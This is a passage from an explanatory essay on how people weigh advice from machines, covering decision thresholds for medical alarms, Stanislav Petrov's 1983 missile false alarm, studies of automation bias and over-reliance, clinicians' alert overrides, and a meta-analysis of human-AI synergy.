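If ρ is above 0.5, the formula gives the software a weight of more than 1 and the doctor a negative weight. At ρ = 0.75, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, and the combined estimate is 16.25 kg, which is further from the doctor's estimate than the software's is. The negative weight is correct because, at such a high correlation, the gap between the two estimates gives some indication of the direction of their shared error. But few hospitals could measure ρ well enough to rely on this, and a doctor who has only a rough idea that the correlation is high would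 do better to use the software's estimate unchanged.

The formula also treats an error of 2 kg as four times as bad as an error of 1 kg, and an overestimate as no worse than an underestimate. The second assumption is wrong for a drug that is dangerous in overdose. *Forecast combinations* cites research showing that the best weights can change a lot when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. A doctor could also combine the estimates first and then choose a cautious dose.

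### What the person knows and the machine doesn't

The child's weight shows that an adviser can be accurate and still add nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a machine's marginal value as how much it improves the decision, given what the human already knows. Software that summarises an X-ray a radiologist has just read may have almost no marginal value to her, although it would help someone who can't read X-rays. A new version can also score higher in tests without helping her more, if it has only got better at finding what she finds anyway.

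A hospital choosing between two products should therefore ask which one catches more of what its own doctors miss, and that may be the product with the lower overall accuracy. Two readers may make different errors on the same image, however. Screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram because one may see what the other overlooks.

The same reasoning applies to what the doctor knows. Suppose the alarm with a likelihood ratio of 18 goes off for a patient who had major surgery this morning. The operation has raised his heart rate and white-cell count, but the software has no record of the operation. If the alarm goes off for 30% of such patients who don't have the condition, the likelihood ratio for him is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, and the probability that he has it is about 3%. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the doctor would be right not to treat him, even though the alarm is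 still as accurate on patients in general.

She may also have seen something that makes the illness more likely, such as a wound that looks infected. If the chance of illness is 10% before the alarm, the alarm raises it to 67%.

Both adjustments work only if the software lacks the doctor's information and that information changes how likely this particular alarm is to be false. If the software already uses the patient's age, and the doctor lowers her estimate of the risk because he is young, she counts his age twice. She is also guessing at the 30%, and a doctor who wants to dismiss an alert can nearly always think of a reason. The Kenyan clinicians who ignored correct red alerts may have thought they had good reasons.

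Researchers have trouble here too, because they can't easily list everything a person knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that an upper limit on performance calculated from the recorded data assumes the data include all the relevant information the human had. A doctor who has talked to the patient could in principle exceed that limit.

### When another check is worth the delay

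After the first alarm, the doctor with a 4.8% threshold can treat now or order a second test that is as accurate as the alarm and independent of it. The expected loss from treating now is 0.85 units, which is the chance that the patient is not ill times the loss from one false alarm.

If she orders the test, there is an 18% chance that it will come back positive, which would raise the probability of illness to 77%. A negative result would lower the probability to 1.9%, and she wouldn't treat. The expected loss under this plan is 0.35, with 0.04 from unnecessary treatment and 0.31 from missed cases. The test therefore lowers the expected loss by about half a unit, as long as waiting for the result does no harm.

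Waiting harms the patients who are ill and get treatment late. They make up 13.8% of those who set off the alarm, so the test is worth the delay if the delay harms each of them by less than 0.496 / 0.138, or about 3.6 units, which is 18% of the harm from a miss. If an hour's wait does more harm than this, she should treat at once.

A test can be useless even when waiting for it does no harm. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment would be about 1%. Even a negative test would leave the probability at 1.9%, above the threshold, so the doctor would treat whatever the result. Before ordering a test, a doctor should be able to name a result that would change what she does.

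A doctor can often act on a recommendation while still checking it, for example by starting antibiotics and continuing to look for another cause. A pilot who hears "climb" from TCAS II has little time to check anything. Any check on a recommendation to launch missiles has to come before the launch, because nobody can call the missiles back.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and a screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later, that he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After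 23 minutes nothing had hit the Soviet Union, and he knew he had been right.

Stanislav Petrov judged the 1983 missile alarm false mainly because of the number of missiles. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that he decided nobody starts a war with just five. He also distrusted the satellites, which had gone into service before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

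Here is the reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any one night was one in 10,000, the satellites were sure to detect it, and they raised a false alarm one night in 100. An alarm then means about a 1% chance of attack. If one attack in 20 would begin with as few as five missiles, and half of all false alarms would show that few, a report of five cuts the chance to about 0.1%. Petrov was much less sure that the alarm was false, and told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50. To reach that figure with the same likelihoods, he would have had to put the chance of an attack that night at about 9% before the siren, which may not have seemed absurd in such a tense year.

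The later alerts should have added little to the first. Forden and colleagues think the satellite, Cosmos 1382, had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana, and that the number of reported launches rose as more clouds reflected the light. This is their best guess, but it is widely accepted. If they are right, all five reports came from one satellite and had one cause. The "highest" reliability rating had the same weakness. Petrov recalled that each alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, but further checks on the same satellite's data would not necessarily identify a reflection.

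The missing confirmation is harder to interpret. Several accounts mention that ground radar showed nothing. But Forden and colleagues write that radar could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, since radar detects missiles only once they rise above the horizon. A note added to a reprint of their article, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), cites an interview in which Petrov said he had decided in under five minutes. If so, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way, so they provided no evidence either way at that point. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) also mentions a lack of telescope confirmation. An optical view of the launch sites could have provided evidence immediately, but the accounts don't agree on who was watching or with what.

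The accounts also disagree on larger matters, including what Petrov told his superiors. The BBC first says he decided not to report the launches to them, then describes him phoning to report a malfunction. Chatham House also says he passed the information up as a false alarm. The alert had probably gone to the general staff automatically. The story stayed secret until the early 1990s, and much of it rests on Petrov's own memory.

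The BBC suggests that Petrov may have saved the world, because Soviet protocol called for retaliation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched on that information. Several levels of command stood above Petrov, and Podvig says the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command and fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig knows the Soviet plans well, so his account deserves more weight than the popular one, though nobody can know whether frightened leaders would have followed the plan. He still thinks Petrov's decision took courage.

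Petrov's rule about five missiles would not have worked on 9 November 1979. Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that displays at three American command posts that morning showed a massive Soviet strike, the pattern officers expected. Somebody had put a realistic training tape into the warning computer. Within minutes the officers looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, found no sign of missiles and cancelled the alert. Forden adds that the Soviet Union might have launched missiles by mistake in 1983 if the sun had produced hundreds of false launch signals instead of five.

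The officers in 1979 therefore had a better method than Petrov, because it didn't depend on the false alarm looking implausible. Petrov had no second set of satellites to check the warning against. The year after his false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to watch the American missile fields from a second angle, where the same reflection could not appear.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

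Over-reliance is usually defined as following machine advice when it is wrong. A doctor who treats after an alarm with a 15% chance of being right will be over-relying by this definition most of the time, even though the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated is great enough to justify treating. To judge the decision, an analyst has to compare it with what a rational person could have done with the same information.

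In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure reliance using only cases where the person's first answer differs from the machine's. Reliance is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the machine. The right level is the one a rational decision-maker would choose if she knew how often the person and the machine were each correct in each kind of case.

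In an invented example, a doctor and a program disagree on a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, so exactly one of them is right each time. The program is right on 45 of the 50 clear scans but only 15 of the 50 blurred ones. The doctor accepts the program's answer on 40 of the clear scans and 20 of the blurred ones.

| Way of deciding | Expected correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor's first answer | 40 |
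| Always follow the program | 60 |
| What the doctor actually does | 64 |
| Follow the program 60 times, in the best-chosen cases | 76 |
| Follow the program on clear scans only | 80 |

The best policy follows the program 50 times and she follows it 60 times, so she over-relies on it. But over-reliance accounts for only four (80 minus 76) of the 16 answers she loses, which Guo and colleagues call the reliance loss. She loses the other 12 because she follows the program on the wrong scans, which they call the discrimination loss. A warning to trust the program less could recover at most the first four. To recover the rest, she has to learn that it does badly on blurred images.

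The framework also shows whether choosing between the human and the machine case by case could have helped. The baseline is the better of always following the human and always following the machine, which here is 60 correct answers. Careful choice can add at most 20 more, and the doctor has gained four of those.

Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a program's help. The program was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by also consulting them. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown that people using the program do better than the program alone. Participants who saw the program's accuracy rate were better at telling when to follow it than those who saw a heat map of its reasons.

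Another experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and a program about as accurate as the participants. With the program's help, participants did better than they or the program did alone, but they captured only a small part of the possible gain. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following the program on the wrong questions. Participants also followed it too often, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was why explanations didn't help, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall.

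The size of that loss is uncertain because, when every question is different, an analyst can't measure how often the program is right on each kind of question. Guo and colleagues' main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the observed results in advance, which exaggerates the room for improvement. They acknowledge the problem and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases and used a more cautious estimate.

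### When the numbers are missing

A doctor rarely knows a base rate precisely, and often doesn't need to. With a likelihood ratio of 18 and a threshold of 4.8%, she should act on the alarm if more than about 0.28% of such patients have the condition, so she should act whether the true figure is 1% or 3%. If her estimate ranges from 0.1% to 1%, the base rate is worth finding out because that range includes the 0.28% cutoff.

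The same applies to disputes about how bad each kind of error is. At a probability of 15.4%, acting is right whenever a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Two doctors who put the ratio at 10 and at 50 would both act, so they don't need to settle their difference. A doctor who puts it at 3 would not act, and no accuracy figure will resolve that disagreement. The Pathfinder team left the treatment decision to doctors and patients for this reason.

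Planners can also change how much harm a missed warning would do. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike will regard a missed warning as disastrous, which lowers its threshold for launching, but it can wait if its missiles can survive an attack. If Podvig is right, Soviet plans protected against a false alarm in this way more than any single officer did.

Uncertainty about the adviser itself is a bigger problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a rational person who does not know exactly how a machine's predictions relate to the truth. This uncertainty makes it much harder for her to find a rule for using the predictions that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring them. She may still benefit on average, but the lack of a guarantee matters when one error could be catastrophic.

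Sometimes the person who acts doesn't know that a machine was involved. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a CNN report that the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of false intelligence about its cargo. An analyst had used AI to produce the intelligence, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. The public account doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI. An officer who receives such intelligence can't assign it a likelihood ratio, or tell whether a second report that agrees with it comes from the same source.

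Records can't supply the numbers for an event that has never happened. In 1979 and 1980, American command posts held more than 3,000 conference calls about possible missile launches, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, and no attack followed. By the 3/n rule, the chance that such a call meant an attack was probably below 0.1%. But the rule assumes that the next call resembles the earlier ones, and an officer in a crisis would doubt that. He also couldn't look up the system's sensitivity to a real attack, since there had never been one.

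## How do people in fact weigh advice from machines?

A doctor who knows how accurate she and the software are can work out how much weight to give its recommendation, as the previous section showed. She seldom knows this, so she relies on her impression of the software, which can be too favorable or too unfavorable. In experiments, some people keep taking advice from a program that is wrong every time, and others stop using a program that performs better than they do.

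### Weight of advice

When the recommendation is a number, researchers usually ask each participant for a first estimate, show her the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far she moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the doctor who put a child's weight at 20 kg settles on 18 kg after seeing the software's estimate of 17 kg, she has moved 2 of the 3 kg towards that estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.67. It would be 0 if she ignored the software, 0.5 if she split the difference and 1 if she copied it.

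Whether a weight of 0.67 is appropriate depends on how accurate the machine is compared with the doctor. In the earlier example, the best weight was 0.8, assuming independent errors. If the doctor had been more accurate by the same margin, the best weight would have been 0.2, and 0.67 would be far too high.

The measure is also unreliable when the doctor's first estimate is close to the advice. If she starts at 17.2 kg and ends at 16.9 kg, her weight of advice is 1.5, although she has hardly changed her mind. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Averages can also hide differences between people. The average weight is 0.5 in a group where everyone settles halfway between their own estimate and the advice. It is also 0.5 in a group where half the members ignore the software and the other half copy it, including all of its errors, however large.

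### Four outcomes, and why agreement reveals nothing

A diagnosis can't move part of the way towards the advice, so researchers instead count how often people change their answer. The informative cases are those in which only the person's first answer or only the advice is right.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the machine |
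| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table: the share of cases in the first two rows where the person switched to the right answer, and the share in the last two rows where she kept it. Both would be 100% for someone who always knew when to follow the advice. In the trial of CORA, which answered questions about skin disease with cited sources, doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and kept it in 31 of 48 (65%).

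How often a person agrees with a machine does not show how much she relies on it, because she may have reached the same answer on her own. Suppose two doctors each end up agreeing with a program on 90 of 100 scans. The first had already reached the program's answer on 88 before seeing it, so she changed her answer in only 2 of 12 disagreements. The second had reached it on 60, so she changed her answer in 30 of 40.

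*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 8 of which report how often people agreed with the advice, alongside better measures. About half of the 22 use an older scoring method that counts people as over-relying whenever their final answer matches wrong advice, even if they had made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

Asking for a first answer solves this problem, but a doctor who has committed herself to a diagnosis may then defend it. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert, by contrast, may not have thought about sepsis at all. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used people with no expertise in the task, so the experiments are weak evidence of what specialists do.

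### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on forecasting. In some, participants used application files to predict how well business students would do. Before choosing a forecaster, some participants saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out, some saw a human's, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to stake their pay on the model's next forecasts or on a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

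*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found, by contrast, that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then saw a second estimate. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, and others that the same estimate came from other people. On average, participants moved their guesses about 45% of the way toward the estimate when it was attributed to an algorithm and about 30% when it was attributed to people. Participants also favoured the algorithm when they predicted which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive.

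Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm fail, while those in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had watched the model make errors, as every forecaster does. People's preference for the algorithm was also weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

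A newer set of experiments shows both patterns in the same task. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants hard two-option questions on physics, probability and similar subjects. Each participant discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. The fifth conversation tested how much that record mattered.

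When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In another of the experiments, language models persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

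So people seem to trust the machine at first and turn against it once they see it fail. The questions probably made errors unusually hard to notice. Undergraduates who answered them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so few participants could have caught a mistake from their own knowledge. A specialist should catch more. But without feedback, people did not detect even an adviser that was wrong every time, which should be much easier to detect than one that is wrong once in fifty cases.

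Doctors rarely get feedback as quickly or as clearly as these participants did. In the sepsis example, a patient who recovers after an alert and antibiotics may never have had sepsis.

### A program with a favourite answer

People can also become wary because a program's advice looks implausible. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people in Britain to diagnose fictitious patients who had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used two programs, each for 60 patients. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. This class imbalance made the second program suggest dengue too often. The researchers selected the cases so that both programs were right exactly half the time.

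| | Balanced program | Program that favoured dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, advice right: switched to the right answer | 55% | 12% |
| Person right, advice wrong: kept the right answer | 58% | 75% |

Participants resisted the second program's errors better, but they also rejected nearly all of its good advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as a form of algorithm aversion, in which people notice a systematic bias and stop following the advice.

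The study also looked at base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common a condition is. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Before seeing any advice, participants correctly chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced program then cut the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth. Advice from the other program raised those odds by more than half, as calculated from the reported odds ratios. Over the 60 patients, participants using the other program also increasingly chose dengue in their first answers, before seeing its advice on that patient. The researchers added this last analysis after registering their plan, so the result needs replication.

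On this account, people absorbed the program's bias even while rejecting most of its advice. The choice of patients may also explain the results, because they came from a data set with equal numbers of all three diseases, which made dengue much more common in the test than the instructions implied. Someone who rejected "dengue" because it is rare in Europe was reasoning well, but would count as under-relying on the program whenever the patient had dengue. Someone who chose dengue more often as the test went on may have correctly concluded that these patients were unusual. The experiment shows that a biased adviser changes people's answers, but it is less clear that it makes their reasoning worse.

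### Following a wrong assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments at the Wharton School in which they sometimes made a chatbot give wrong answers. They used seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

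In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

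| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their study, people with access to a chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

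The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. It covers only problems on which participants chose to ask the chatbot, and they probably asked more often when they were unsure. People working alone also got more than half of the problems wrong, and the wrong answer to such a problem is usually the tempting one. Many who followed the faulty chatbot would therefore have made the same mistake without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large.

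The term is also stronger than the data can support, because a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the results as one who copied the answer without reading it.

Although this chatbot's advice was wrong half the time, participants who had it got about 51% of the problems right on average, compared with 46% for those working alone. If people kept responding to advice in the same way, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise the average score. But the chatbot also led people to make errors on problems they would otherwise have solved, so a higher average is not reassuring where a single wrong answer can kill someone.

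The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each problem. The time limit lowered accuracy, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Hurried people were worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, and about two-thirds of the time they gave another wrong answer instead.

In the third experiment, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they still followed it more often than not, but they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. The same participants received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects,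 but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. Researchers began studying it in aviation, long before chatbots existed. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite other evidence against it.

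Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help (Aviation Today, 2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had only the instruments did better than those who also had the computer, and Aviation Today describes the difference in response rates as large.

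*Automation*, a report on the same line of research, compared performance on identical events with and without the computer aid to test whether inattentive students would have missed the same events anyway. It attributes the omission errors to the aid itself and not to general complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. As with the Wharton chatbot, the overall effect depends on how often the machine fails and how serious each failure is.

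Because the earlier subjects were students in a basic simulator, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots also made both kinds of error. Telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. However, this comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. More troublingly, pilots often "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there. If a false memory supports the machine's recommendation, asking the pilot afterwards why he followed it will not reveal that he failed to check.

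### Automation bias in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues looked for commission errors among specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a grade that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten of these grades were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

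| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the left-hand column shows their results with correct advice, not without advice, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Unaided radiologists would presumably have scored somewhere in between.

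The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI system, and as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The artificial setup could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists who saw so many errors had more reason to become suspicious than they would in practice, where a rare error might more easily go unnoticed. But they may also have taken less care, because no patient depended on their grades.

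A smaller study suggests that experience can protect people from wrong advice when they can check it directly. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. They may have done better than the experts in the mammography study because they could inspect the spot the AI marked, whereas a BI-RADS grade gives only a conclusion. With nine readers, the difference could also be chance.

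Omission errors occur in radiology too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Unlike the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, this one compared assisted readers with the same readers working alone. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers can treat the absence of a prompt as advice that there is nothing to find.

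People may defer to advice from human experts as readily as to advice from machines. The same review cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice, labelled as an AI system's for some and as a human expert's for others. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. The doctors misled by language models may therefore have been swayed as much by the authority of a confident second opinion as by the fact that a computer wrote it.

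### Ignored alerts

Clinicians sometimes follow bad computer suggestions when reading mammograms, but they also dismiss many computer warnings. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and drugs that may build up in damaged kidneys, and doctors can either change the order or override the warning. In a 2006 review of such systems, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

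A high override rate does not show that the doctors were wrong. Nanji, Slight and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014) and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% to be appropriate, though this share varied widely by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
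|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Allergy warnings often appear because someone once recorded a mild side effect as an allergy, or because the patient has already taken the drug safely. A doctor who knows this is right to prescribe the drug anyway. Doctors overrode kidney warnings just as often, but usually without good reason. By these figures, they wrongly dismissed about 69% of all kidney warnings but only about 6% of allergy warnings. The main problem is which alerts doctors override, rather than how many.

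False alarms help to explain why staff give alerts a low priority. With the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan, only one flagged patient in 38 had sepsis that staff were not already treating in time. If evaluating a patient takes ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours on alerts for each patient whose treatment they might improve. Six hours is worth spending to save a life if staff have the time. But on a busy ward those hours come from other patients, some of whom are visibly getting worse, so a nurse who gives such alerts a low priority may be using her time well.

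That defence covers only part of what people do. Staff should check every alert of a type that is worth checking, unless they know something that makes a particular alert less likely to be true, and the hospital should switch off other types or raise their thresholds. But some people respond about as often as they think the alerts are right, such as checking one in ten when a tenth of them are real. If they choose at random, they find only a tenth of the real cases.

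The habit of dismissing one kind of alert can also spread to another. A doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless allergy warnings may dismiss the next kidney warning just as quickly, because it appears in the same kind of box and takes the same click to remove. The nearly equal override rates are consistent with this but don't prove it.

Clinicians learn more from experience about false alarms than about missed cases. A nurse who examines a patient after a false alert can often see at once that he is well, and she remembers the wasted time. When the software misses a case, she sees no alert, and if the patient deteriorates the next day, she may never learn that the software should have warned her. She can therefore come to distrust the alerts while still assuming that a patient without one is safe.

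## Does a person with a machine adviser decide better than either alone?

Clinicians who dismiss good alerts and accept bad advice may still decide better with a machine's help than without it. A person and a machine together show augmentation if they do better than the person alone. Synergy is much harder to achieve, because it requires them to do better than either the person or the machine alone.

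### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on questions such as which patients would recover. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing, against many objections, that the comparison raised a real problem.

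In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were, on average, about 10% more accurate than clinicians. The mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Reviewers of this research generally conclude that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. In the Leeds program for abdominal pain, a surgeon examined the patient and the computer combined the findings.

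Meehl also described a case in which a person should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its builders had no examples to learn from.

A broken leg is a fact anyone can check, and it almost settles the question. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. A doctor may feel that a patient looks too healthy for his score, but she seldom knows how often such feelings are right.

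For a yes-or-no prediction where both kinds of error are equally bad, an override helps only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 100 errors are due to exceptional facts it doesn't account for, such as a broken leg. A clinician who overrides it in only those ten cases gets 910 right. If she also overrides it in 50 cases that merely look exceptional, and the formula was right in 45 of them, she corrects five more errors but introduces 45 new ones. Her total falls to 870, which is worse than the formula's 900 even though she caught all ten real exceptions.

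### People and AI together

Most early studies compared a clinician with a formula, so they couldn't show how well a clinician would do after seeing the formula's answer. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results.

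They used Hedges' g to compare results on different scales. It is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: together, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
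| Synergy where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People clearly did better with AI advice than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Most of the language-model trials described earlier fit this pattern.

The synergy figure is slightly harsh on human-machine pairs. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair with whichever member had scored higher alone, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. An organisation also has to run its own test to find out whether the person or the machine is better. Few do, and Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. A hospital that only compares its doctors with and without the software can measure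 augmentation, but it can't tell whether the software would have done better alone.

One experiment in the meta-analysis illustrates why the relative skill of the person and the AI matters. Its two tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
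| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A participant can often see when the AI has mislabeled a bird, but someone who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

There was also less to gain on the reviews, as in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews. With 55% accuracy, the participants did little better than guessing, so their own opinions gave them little basis for correcting the AI.

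AI systems have improved much since June 2023 and are now probably better than people at more of these tasks. If the pattern holds, a similar review of current systems would find even less synergy.

The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that almost all of this variation came from differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Synergy was −0.27 for decisions among fixed options, which include most diagnoses, and 0.19 for creative tasks such as writing, although the 0.19 could be due to chance. Adding explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

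More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to the person. Only three experiments assigned in advance some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing the work this way works better.

### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

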